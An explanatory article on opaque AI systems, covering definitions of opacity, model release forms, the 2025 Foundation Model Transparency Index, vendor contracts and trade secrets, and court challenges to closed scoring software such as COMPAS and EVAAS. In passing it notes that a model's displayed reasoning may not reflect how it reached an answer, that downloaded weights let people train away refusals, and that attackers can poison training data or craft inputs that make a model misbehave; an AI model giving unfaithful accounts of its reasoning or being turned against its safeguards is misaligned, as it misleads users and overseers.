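# Opaque AI systems: why users cannot see how a model reaches its output

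## What is an opaque AI system?

An opaque AI system gives its user an answer without showing how it got from the input to that answer. Lending software that returns only "refuse" is opaque in this sense, and so is a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers. The owner may keep the workings secret, or the workings may be available for anyone to download and still not show why the system gave this answer rather than another. People use "black box" for both cases, meaning a thing they know only by its inputs and outputs. The two cases differ in practice, because publishing the workings ends secrecy but may do very little for a reader who cannot understand them.

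### Code, weights and access

Most opaque AI systems are machine-learning models. A model consists of code, which programmers write, and weights, which are numbers that a computer works out during training. In a neural network, the code sets out layers of simple units and the arithmetic for passing numbers from one layer to the next. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, explains that when a model gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts these strengths so that the model does better. A large model goes through billions or trillions of examples. An explainer from IBM describes GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model on which the first ChatGPT ran, as 577 spreadsheets in a fixed order. Each cell holds one small number, which is a weight.

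A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they no longer change by the time the developer releases the model. The model uses these same weights to answer every question. Its output is *f*(*x*; *w*), where the code fixes the function *f*, training fixes the weights *w*, and the user supplies only the input *x*.

How much of a model users can access depends on how the developer releases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access. At the most restrictive level, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. Other models are available only through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney v7, or through an API, an interface that lets a program send inputs to a hosted model and receive its outputs. Some APIs also let customers train the model further for their own needs. All of these models are closed, because the developer releases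 neither the weights nor the code. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, have weights that anyone can download. A few developers also release the training data and training code.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight only if the developer supplies more than its weights (its learned numbers). The developer must also supply the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into the units the model works on), a description of the architecture, and enough code to run any input and get the full list of probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. They describe a closed model as a hidden procedure that may contain one or more language models, along with processing before and after. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system built around models, with web access and content processing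 attached. When it declines to answer, the user cannot tell from outside whether the refusal came from a model or from a filter behind it.

### The oracle

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) gives a compact definition of opacity. Another researcher, Lipton, had complained that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although conference papers used it as if it did. So Doran, Schulz and Besold counted words such as "explain" and "interpret" in a decade of proceedings from computational linguistics, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science. They noticed that researchers sometimes want to know how a system works, and at other times how one particular input led to one particular output.

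"What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?" defines an opaque system as one in which the mechanisms that map inputs to outputs are invisible to the user. It compares such a system to an oracle that answers questions "without indicating how and why predictions are made". A system may be opaque, for example, because an organisation licenses closed-source AI from a firm that does not want to reveal how its product works. It may also be opaque because it relies on a genuine black-box method, where even inspecting the algorithm or its implementation gives no insight into how the system actually gets from input to output.

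The word "invisible" does not quite fit that last case. Someone who has downloaded a neural network can print every number in it and follow every multiplication between question and answer, so in one sense nothing is hidden. If "mechanism" means this arithmetic, the definition makes every downloadable model transparent. The definition covers such a network only if "mechanism" means a higher-level account in which a person could recognise a reason. Doran and colleagues seem to intend this, since they write of the system's "actual reasoning", but they do not say what the account would have to contain.

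They contrast opaque systems with two other kinds. In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs. A regression model is interpretable because a reader can compare the weights on its variables to see which matter most. They think deep neural networks are unlikely to be interpretable by most users, since these networks may learn their own features from the input and then transform them in non-linear ways.

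A comprehensible system produces symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its output, and the user builds an explanation from them. Doran and colleagues give the example of a photograph with labels for the objects in it. The user recognizes that such objects are often found together in a factory, and so makes sense of the system's conclusion. How comprehensible a system is depends on how easily the user can put the symbols together.

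A comprehensible system doesn't have to show users its internal workings, so it "can be opaque while emitting symbols a user can reason over". A vendor could prevent users from inspecting the factory-spotting software, and every label would still appear on the screen. But users have to work out for themselves how the labels relate to the conclusion. Doran and colleagues warn that two users with different background knowledge may arrive at different explanations of the same output. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the labels played any part in producing the conclusion. Similarly, the reasoning text that many language models now produce before an answer gives users something to reason over, but it may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

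Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, think the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems is unnecessary in practice. They focus on fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model. An explanation can be less accurate when the model's inner workings are inaccessible, but a measure of fidelity already includes that loss of accuracy. This seems right for a developer choosing a method. It is less help to a customer of locked software, who cannot check the explanation against the model. For that customer, whether the inner workings are open and whether the output comes with a helpful explanation are still separate questions.

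### Three reasons for not seeing

Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company or institution may keep an algorithm secret to protect itself. The person looking may lack the technical skill to read code. The third cause is a mismatch between how machine learning works, by optimising over a very large number of dimensions at once, and how people reason and assign meaning. Burrell illustrates this mismatch with a handwriting recogniser and a spam filter.

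Doran and colleagues describe two routes to opacity. Secrecy corresponds to the first, in which the licensor will not reveal the workings, and the mismatch corresponds to the second, in which inspecting the black box gives no insight. Lack of skill matches neither route, but their definition still covers it because of the words "to the user". Someone who cannot read programs cannot see how a short program works, even if it is written in a common language and published in full.

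The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity. It also usefully points out that policy should depend on the source of the opacity. Disclosure rules address secrecy, while a lack of skill calls for teaching users or having an expert read on their behalf. Neither approach resolves the mismatch between a model's mathematics and human reasoning, because even an expert with full access has trouble following the model.

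### Relative to a person and a time

Humphreys (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science titled *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, supplies the definition that Burrell leaves out. It concerns simulations in which a computer works through equations that nobody can solve on paper. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements" is unknown to the agent at that time. These elements are roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe the result.

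Whether something is opaque depends on both the person and the time. Humphreys illustrates the role of the person with a mathematical proof, in which one reader considers a step essential to the justification and another considers it trivial enough to leave out. To illustrate the role of time, he supposes that mathematicians find exact solutions to equations that now need a computer. The relation between the model and its application would then no longer be opaque, although nothing about the world or the equations would have changed.

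Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, on which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most of computational science is like this for human beings, since the calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on Crooked Timber, applies the idea to current language models: neither users nor engineers can survey, in real time, the steps that lead to an output. This does not rule out researchers reconstructing some of those steps afterwards.

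Under Humphreys's definition, one unknown element is enough to make a program opaque to someone. This is so strict that almost every program is opaque to almost everybody. In a footnote, he allows that others could define partial and full opacity, and San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, defends treating opacity as a matter of degree. Degrees are useful for AI because, under a yes-or-no definition, a model is equally opaque to an engineer who knows its architecture and training data, but not what its individual weights contribute, and to a customer who knows none of this.

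The word "relevant" also needs interpretation. Humphreys says that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, and he notes that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what goes on inside it before trusting the display. For a lending formula, it is fairly clear that the terms of the formula are relevant and the voltages in the chip are not. For a language model, it is much less clear whether the relevant elements are the individual multiplications or some larger pattern made out of them. The word "mechanism" in the definition by Doran and colleagues leaves the same question open.

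*Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations not to human limits but to their developers, who fail to follow good software engineering practice and so write code that is hard to maintain and check. This is a serious rival explanation for hand-written simulation code, but it applies poorly to trained models, because tidying the code around a network does not make its weights any easier to read.

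### Four systems compared

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula *S* = 3*m* − *y*, where *m* is the number of missed payments in the past year and *y* is the number of full years in the current job, and refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with two missed payments and a new job scores 6, so the lender refuses her. If the lender has published the formula, she can see why. She can also see that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, which would have lowered her score to 3, or with two years in the job, which would have lowered it to 4.

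If a software firm owns the same formula, keeps it secret and licenses it to the lender, the applicant learns only that the system refused the application. Besold and Uckelman (2018) discuss almost exactly this reply in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. They argue that "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for the refusal, but it explains no more than "because I said so" does to a child who wants a second piece of candy. The published formula met both conditions they set for an explanation, which are that it bears on the purpose of the question and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way.

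The table adds two language models and covers the same questions for each system. "User" here means an ordinary adult who can follow simple arithmetic.

| System | May the user look? | Would looking explain the output? | Where the opacity comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published linear score | Yes | Yes | None for this user |
| Licensed score with a secret formula | No | Yes, if the formula is this simple | Secrecy |
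| Open-weight language model | Yes | Not to this user; specialists can sometimes recover part of it | Mismatch between the computation and human reasoning |
| Closed language model | No | No more than with the open-weight model | Secrecy and mismatch together |

The licensed score and the open-weight model are opaque for different reasons. The software firm could make the licensed score understandable by disclosing how it is calculated, which would take one page. The open-weight model is still opaque even though its weights are already public. Michaelov and colleagues draw a similar distinction for research. They hold that a closed model can never support a study of internal mechanisms, and that an open-weight model is only sometimes sufficient, because the researcher may also need the training data or the training code.

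Secrecy is only part of what makes a closed language model opaque, though it is conspicuous enough to be mistaken for the whole problem. If the vendor released the weights, the model would move up one row in the table, to the position of the open-weight model. That alone would not tell users why the model gave a certain answer, and they would still know far less about how their result was reached than the applicant with the published formula. Releasing the weights would still help researchers, who could then run a fixed version and separate the model from the filters around it.

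### Opaque to whom?

Under this definition, whether a system is opaque depends on who is looking at it. The published score is opaque to someone who cannot follow a weighted sum, but not to someone who can. The same system can therefore be opaque and not opaque at once, which looks like a defect in the definition.

Much of the field accepts that how well a model can be understood depends on who is trying to understand it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed about 400 contributions, begins its definition of explainability with "Given a certain audience" and treats understanding as dependent on both the model and the person. Markus and colleagues say that their terms depend on whether the user is a developer, the owner who deploys the system, or an end-user such as a clinician.

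A relative definition is useful because people ask for explanations for different purposes. Besold and Uckelman take the question "Why is that car red?" In a physics lesson, the answer is about wavelengths of light. Among friends who know that the owner usually prefers other colours, the answer may be that the dealer had no other car. Doran and colleagues make a similar point with a doctor, who gives a patient the main indicators but gives other doctors the technical reasoning from symptoms and test results to diagnosis. The doctor is a comprehensible system to the patient and an interpretable one to the other doctors. A relative definition can also account for partial disclosure. If the software firm shows its formula to a regulator in confidence, the score is no longer opaque to the regulator but is still opaque to the applicant.

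But the relative definition doesn't give lawyers and buyers a property they can write into a contract and check. A vendor whose own engineers understand the product can call it transparent and tell baffled customers that they need training. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also concede that it is hard to gauge objectively whether an audience has understood something. Even the term "the user" is ambiguous. With licensed lending software, it might mean the bank that bought the licence, the clerk at the screen, or the applicant, who never touches the system but has the most at stake.

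In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) raises a deeper objection to accounts in the tradition of Humphreys and Burrell, which attribute opacity to some limitation of the person looking, such as missing skill or human nature itself. Alvarado argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from such limits nor changes with them. Most of Humphreys's definition is compatible with this claim, because it specifies when a process is opaque to someone without specifying the cause. A brick wall, for example, is opaque to every onlooker because of its own properties. The objection does apply to *essential* opacity, because the phrase "given the nature of X" in its definition attributes the opacity to the onlooker.

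The losses are smaller if whoever calls a system opaque also says who it is opaque to, and then asks whether someone better placed could understand it. A reader who knows basic arithmetic can understand the published score, while understanding the licensed score takes an engineer from the firm that owns it. Replacing a lay user with an expert who has every file changes much less for the open-weight language model, because she may recover part of the computation but still cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer. So the definition's dependence on the user, which looked like its weak point, matters least for the systems that are hardest to read. The definition still depends on time. Experts cannot read the weights at the present *t*, but that is fairly weak evidence that no human ever could.

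## What do AI vendors keep closed, and why?

How much of a model outsiders can study depends first on what its vendor releases. Some vendors provide only the model's answers, while a few publish nearly everything they used to build it. This choice limits what customers can check and determines whether they still have a working system after the vendor discontinues the product.

### Four forms of delivery

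With a hosted API, the model stays on the vendor's servers. Customers can test as many inputs as they are willing to pay for, but they cannot inspect the model itself. Unless the vendor promises to keep a version fixed, they also cannot be sure that this month's model is the same as last month's. If the vendor retires the model, customers have only the outputs they saved.

Locked software runs on the customer's own machines. A bank might license a credit-scoring program this way so that applicants' data never leaves its systems. The vendor supplies the program as compiled instructions that a processor can execute but a person cannot easily read. The bank has more control than it would with an API, because the program stays the same until someone installs an update. Staff can rerun an old credit application to check the result, but they still cannot see the formula. A skilled engineer could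 probably reverse-engineer the program, which is one reason vendors write licences that forbid it.

Customers who download open weights can run the model on their own hardware, record the numbers that pass through each layer, and train the model further, even to remove its refusals. The vendor cannot take the copy back. But customers cannot find out what the model learned from without the training data, or rebuild it without the training code.

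A full release includes the training data, so someone with enough computing power could leave out part of it, train the model again and see what changes.

| Form of delivery | What the customer can see | Where it runs | What the customer can alter | What the customer can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API | Outputs and published documentation | The vendor's servers | Settings; sometimes further training through the vendor | Saved outputs |
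| Locked software | Outputs and documentation | The customer's machines | Settings | A fixed copy, usually until the licence ends |
| Open weights | Every weight and every intermediate number | Any machine that is large enough | The model itself | A permanent copy, subject to the licence |
| Full release | The same, plus the training data and code | Any machine that is large enough | The model and the way it learns | Everything needed to rebuild the model |

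Vendors can also choose what to publish about a model regardless of how they deliver it. A vendor that offers a model through an API could describe its training data in detail, and a company that releases its weights could say nothing about how it produced them.

### What the companies disclose

The most systematic record of these disclosures is an annual index that researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products run. The team scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing and labour that went into the company's main model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it after release. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the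 time, and the companies could then contest the results. Companies earn points only for disclosure, so publishing a bad energy figure earns the same point as publishing a good one.

The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, scored 72, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs scored 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

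Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages in it. They earned 15% of the available points on this subject, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 25% on how much people use their models, 26% on the computing used in training, and 29% on who uses the models and for what. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Ten companies gave none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Only IBM and Writer said what their models cost to build, about $10 million for IBM's and $7 to $8 million for Writer's.

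None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to advertise its model, so buyers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the test questions. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on the indicators for basic model information, which include size and architecture. Six companies, including Amazon and xAI, did not publish a protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for API customers to know which model they are using. All 13 did publish their terms of use and a change log.

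The scores partly reflect how willing a company was to write its own report. Seven companies did so for the index, and they average 54. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, and those companies average 25. A company that writes its own report can reveal things that no outsider would have found, which raises its score. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the weights are available, the gap was smaller, at 4.6 points against 3.5. So the companies that did not take part do seem more secretive, though by less than the totals suggest.

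The mean fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote most of the indicators between the two editions. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were altered, split or merged versions of older ones. Many also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The set of companies changed too. The four that the researchers scored for the first time average about 22, and the nine that they scored in both years average 49.

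The specific facts that companies stopped disclosing are better evidence of a decline in transparency, because they do not depend on the scoring. In 2024 AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025 neither company disclosed the same information about its current model. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret, because the 2024 report covered an open-weight model and the 2025 report covered a closed one. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

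### How much "open" means

Five of the 13 companies released the weights of their main model, and they average 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight closed developers. But scores vary widely among the five. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, average 30. Without IBM, the average for open developers drops to 39. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, outscored every open developer except IBM. Wan and colleagues also found that only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model, so the other four open developers fall short of a full release.

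Companies nevertheless use the word "open" for all of this. They borrowed it from software, where programmers who have the source code can usually understand a program, change it and rebuild it. As Axios' *"Open" software needs an AI rethink* (2024) explains, an AI system also includes a model trained on data, so the program code alone is not enough to do any of these things. Meta called its Llama models open source on the grounds that they were free for commercial and non-commercial use. It released the weights of Llama 2 but not the training data.

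Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* distinguishes two common kinds of scheme for judging whether an AI system is open. Some, such as the Stanford index, give the system a score, and others call it either open or closed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, chose a yes-or-no test. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI requires the weights, the code and a detailed description of the training data, but not the data itself. Critics thought this too lenient because nobody can rebuild a model from a description of its data.

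A yes-or-no test of openness is easier to write into a law or a contract, while a score preserves more detail. But the total can mislead. Writer scores 72 and DeepSeek 32, yet a researcher can examine the inside of DeepSeek's model and not Writer's. A journalist asking about energy use would do better with Writer. For most purposes, knowing which parts a company has released is more useful than knowing how open it is overall.

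In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) say that openness can offer transparency and the ability to reuse and extend a model. They accept that the most open systems allow some forms of oversight and experiment. But they argue that openness alone does nothing to weaken the control a few large companies have over AI, because building and deploying large models also takes data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They think companies often use the language of openness in ways that entrench this control.

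This seems right about power, and it is why the table above includes the phrase "any machine that is large enough". A licence to run a very large model is of little use to a small charity that cannot afford the hardware. But this complaint is separate from opacity. If a vendor released a model with all its data and code, outsiders would know a great deal more about it, but the industry could remain as concentrated as before.

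### What the contracts forbid

Vendors of closed models reinforce their control with contract terms. OpenAI's June 2025 services agreement for business customers prohibits them from reverse engineering any aspect of its services or the systems behind them. Reverse engineering means examining a finished product to work out how it was built. The agreement also bars customers from using the output to develop competing AI models, with certain exceptions. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks", in which someone sends a model many inputs and uses the answers to reconstruct or imitate it.

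The terms for individual users are similar. As of July 2026, OpenAI forbids them to try to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models and algorithms, except where the law does not allow such a ban. It also forbids them to extract output automatically or with a program. This rule could apply to people with no interest in competing with OpenAI. A student who wrote a script to submit 5,000 loan applications to the chat service and record how the answers varied with the applicant's name would appear to break it.

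Anthropic's terms are much the same. Under its *K12 Terms*, which apply to schools, customers may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service, and need Anthropic's approval to build a competing product or train a competing model. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, records the same restrictions in Anthropic's general commercial terms, along with a ban on helping anyone else do these things.

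The school terms also make the customer responsible for judging whether the outputs suit its purpose and for warning users that the outputs may be false or misleading. A school therefore has to check the system's answers but may not reverse engineer the system to find out how it produces them. The school can presumably test the outputs, since it could hardly meet its responsibility otherwise. It is less clear when careful testing becomes reverse engineering, so a cautious lawyer might advise a school to limit its tests.

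Buying access to a system does not automatically give a customer the right to send in an auditor. Customers who want that right have to negotiate for it, including courts and benefits offices that license decision software. They have the most bargaining power before signing, while individual users who click "accept" have almost none.

### Trade secrets and patents

Contracts bind only those who agree to them, so vendors rely largely on trade secret law against everyone else. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The European Union adopted a directive with a similar test the same year. A closed model fits this test well because its weights may have cost many millions of dollars to produce, and a rival who obtained them could offer the same service without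 that expense. The vendor can also claim protection for its choice of training data, its training code and its records of failed experiments, which would save a competitor from repeating those experiments.

If a departing employee takes the weights to a rival, the vendor can ask a court to stop the rival from using them and to award damages. But trade secret law does not stop a competitor from using the same training method if it discovers the method independently. Someone who buys a product lawfully may also work out its secret by examining it, and then use what they learn, unless a contract forbids this. Vendors can prevent this with a ban on reverse engineering, which also helps to show a court that they took reasonable steps to protect the secret. The ban on training rival models probably matters even more, because customers can see the model's answers, and it would be hard to argue that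 collecting them is theft.

Vendors could apply for patents, and some do. A patent keeps others from using an invention even if they arrive at it independently. But the inventor has to publish a description that would let a skilled person reproduce it, and protection normally ends 20 years after filing. Software patents have also been harder to defend in the United States since 2014, when the Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable.

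Patent infringement can also be hard for AI companies to detect. If a rival copies a vendor's patented training method inside its own data centre, the rival's customers see only the finished model, so the vendor may never find out. Because other companies' systems are opaque too, publishing a method in exchange for a patent seems unattractive. A trade secret, by contrast, needs no application, takes effect at once and lasts as long as the method stays secret.

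The public learns much more from patents than from trade secrets, because patent law requires inventors to explain their work in exchange for protection, while trade secret law protects work that they keep secret.

### The reasons for secrecy

When vendors explain why they withhold information, they most often mention competitors. Wan and colleagues report that for 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it kept the information private to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific, saying that a rival could infer its approach from the number of calculations used in training, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data. The same worry helps explain why some vendors hide the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, since rivals could train their own models on it.

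IBM's score of 95 counts against this argument. IBM earned every point on the data, computing and methods behind its model, and it is still in business. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences in disclosure come mostly from companies' own choices, and that the market neither forces companies to disclose nor stops them. This is partly persuasive, but IBM's model cost about $10 million and is not among the most powerful, so IBM may have had less to lose. The same researchers report that companies were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most computing to train. Fear of rivals is a more plausible reason for secrecy about those models. It is still a poor reason to withhold how a company handles requests to delete personal data, because that information would help a competitor very little.

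The second common worry is that people will game a system once they know how it works. The published lending score described earlier depends on missed payments and years in the current job. An applicant who knows the formula might pay on time, which is what the lender wants. She might also lie about when she started her job, but the lender can check this with her employer. Gaming does real damage when people can easily change what the system measures without changing what it is meant to detect. A spammer who knows which words a filter looks for can use different ones. Fraud detection has the same weakness, so the risk of gaming is a much stronger reason for secrecy there than in lending.

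Vendors also cite security as a reason for secrecy, an argument the computer security field has long experience with. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Engineers have often regretted ignoring this advice. The chip maker NXP relied on a secret cipher in its Mifare Classic card, which many cities used for public transport. By 2008 researchers had reconstructed the cipher from the chip and broken it. Outside experts could have found the flaws earlier if they had been able to examine the design.

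The lesson carries over to AI only in part. A cipher has a short key that its owner can replace after a leak, but a model has nothing equivalent. Attackers who have the weights can use them to calculate inputs that make the model misbehave, and the vendor cannot repair copies already in circulation. This is a reason to guard the weights, but a much weaker reason to hide what the model learned from or how the vendor tested it. Google says that describing its training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful text where the company is likely to collect it. That is possible, although attackers can already guess that vendors collect text from the largest public websites. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft, so they evidently think some facts about their security are safe to publish.

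Misuse has the longest public history of any reason for keeping language models closed. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recounts that OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 because of the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI later released GPT-2 but became more closed with GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Chatham House criticizes it for not providing even basic documentation of them. A vendor that offers a model only through an API can watch for abuse and cut off abusers, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the weights. This is a strong argument for keeping the weights private when a model could help someone attack a power grid. But the danger of misuse cannot explain why a company would withhold the amount of water used in training, since that figure would not help anyone write abusive messages.

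Each of these arguments supports keeping certain things from certain people, but vendors often withhold much more. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale offered an explanation in his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*, which is mainly about finance, search engines and firms that rate people's reputations. He argued that the secrecy companies defend as protection against competitors also protects them against regulation. If regulators and the public cannot see how a system treats people, they will struggle to show that it breaks the law. People who challenge a system's decisions in court can face the same obstacle.

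Wan and colleagues describe incentives that fit Pasquale's account. Copyright holders are suing several developers over training data, which gives every developer a reason to say less about where its data comes from. Publishing a model's risks may also make it easier for injured customers to sue the company. This is the researchers' interpretation, and no company has given it as its reason. A developer could sincerely fear both its rivals and lawsuits, and outsiders could not tell its motives from its silence.

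Whether a vendor allows confidential inspection is partial evidence of its motive for secrecy. A company does not lose a trade secret by showing it to a regulator or court-appointed expert who is under a duty of confidence. If the inspector keeps the material safe, competitors, spammers and thieves learn nothing from it. A vendor that allows such an inspection may well be worried about its rivals, but a refusal makes Pasquale's explanation much more plausible.

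## What happened when people challenged decisions made by closed, licensed software?

People who lost their liberty, jobs or care after a closed program scored them have asked American courts to order an explanation of the score. Some judges ordered confidential inspections, which vendors tend to resist. Others let the decision stand although nobody outside the company had seen the formula. Most of the disputed software came from outside suppliers, but Idaho's disability formula and New York City's DNA program belonged to the governments themselves, and officials resisted disclosing them in much the same way.

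### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, a private company since renamed Equivant, supplied it to Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, whose staff attached the scores to the reports judges read before sentencing. In 2013 police arrested Eric Loomis in a car used in a shooting. He denied any part in it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and did not contest a charge of operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender, in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), COMPAS rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, although its developer said he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, citing the risk assessment among other reasons.

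Loomis could see his scores and the answers behind them, but not how the program weighed those answers, which the developer treated as a trade secret. He suspected that the software took his sex into account and argued that this violated his rights to equal protection and due process, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017).

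Northpointe had in fact published the outline of one scale. Its 2015 guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum:

score = −*w*₁(age) − *w*₂(age at first arrest) + *w*₃(history of violence) + *w*₄(problems with work and education) + *w*₅(history of noncompliance)

The company did not disclose the five weights. With those and the rules for turning answers into the five quantities, Loomis's lawyer could have recomputed the score with a calculator.

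In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether the secrecy of COMPAS, or its use of gender, violated the right to due process. All seven justices upheld the sentence. They reasoned that Loomis could check the information used for mistakes, since it came from him or from public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The first reason is weak because checking the information does not show how COMPAS weighted it. On gender, the state maintained that COMPAS only compared men with men and women with women. Loomis disputed this, and nobody in court could determine who was right. The justices held that using gender to improve accuracy was permissible and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

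The justices in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* limited how judges could use COMPAS scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include a score must also carry written warnings. The first, as summarized by the legal technology blog eDiscovery Daily, is that the vendor's claim to secrecy has prevented disclosure of how the program weighs factors and sets scores. In her concurrence, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to go further and explain meaningfully, on the record, how they reasoned about the tool. She also complained that the justices got few answers when they asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked.

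The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left his sentence in place and the COMPAS weights secret. Disclosing the weights might not have shortened his sentence, because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same one without the score. Outsiders have since audited COMPAS by comparing its scores with later arrests, which doesn't require access to the weights.

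### Teacher ratings in Houston

Houston's school district licensed a teacher-rating model called EVAAS from the software company SAS. EVAAS estimates a teacher's effect by comparing her students' test results with those it predicts from their earlier scores. The district used low ratings as grounds for ending contracts. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, even from the district, so a teacher facing dismissal could not check whether her rating was correct.

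In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith rejected the claim that the ratings were irrational, but he let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them a fair chance to contest their scores. A clerical error or a bug could have produced a wrong score without the teachers or the district being able to detect it. Even if someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because EVAAS calculates the scores together and rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change the results of others. Smith wrote that if the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave SAS's trade secrets alone.

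The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers for as long as teachers could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The teachers won these terms without proving any error in the formula. Loomis had objected to the same kind of secrecy and lost, most likely because less depended on his score. A sentencing judge also has a criminal record and the facts of the case to consider, while in Houston a low score could be the only grounds for dismissing a teacher.

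### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho used its own formula to set yearly budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, who spent the money on help with daily life. Around 2011, many of the budgets fell sharply, though the people's needs had not changed. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, who brought the case against the state, later said that officials called the formula a trade secret when he asked for it. The formula was the state's own, so no vendor's investment was at stake. A federal court made the state disclose it.

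The formula turned out to be a spreadsheet whose weights officials had fitted to records of past assessments and spending. According to Eppink, they discarded about two-thirds of the records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, and built the formula on the rest. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. The state settled and agreed to develop a new tool.

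Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas judged how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. That year the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm from InterRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers. An outside software firm had turned the algorithm into a program that sorted people into groups using about 60 symptoms and conditions, and each group received a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not tell her which of her answers had put her in the lower group.

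Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people in her position. Colin Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018) that the lawsuit revealed two mistakes in the software firm's implementation of the algorithm. The firm had used a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. One assessor had also recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was literally true, and no programmer could have found that error by reading the code.

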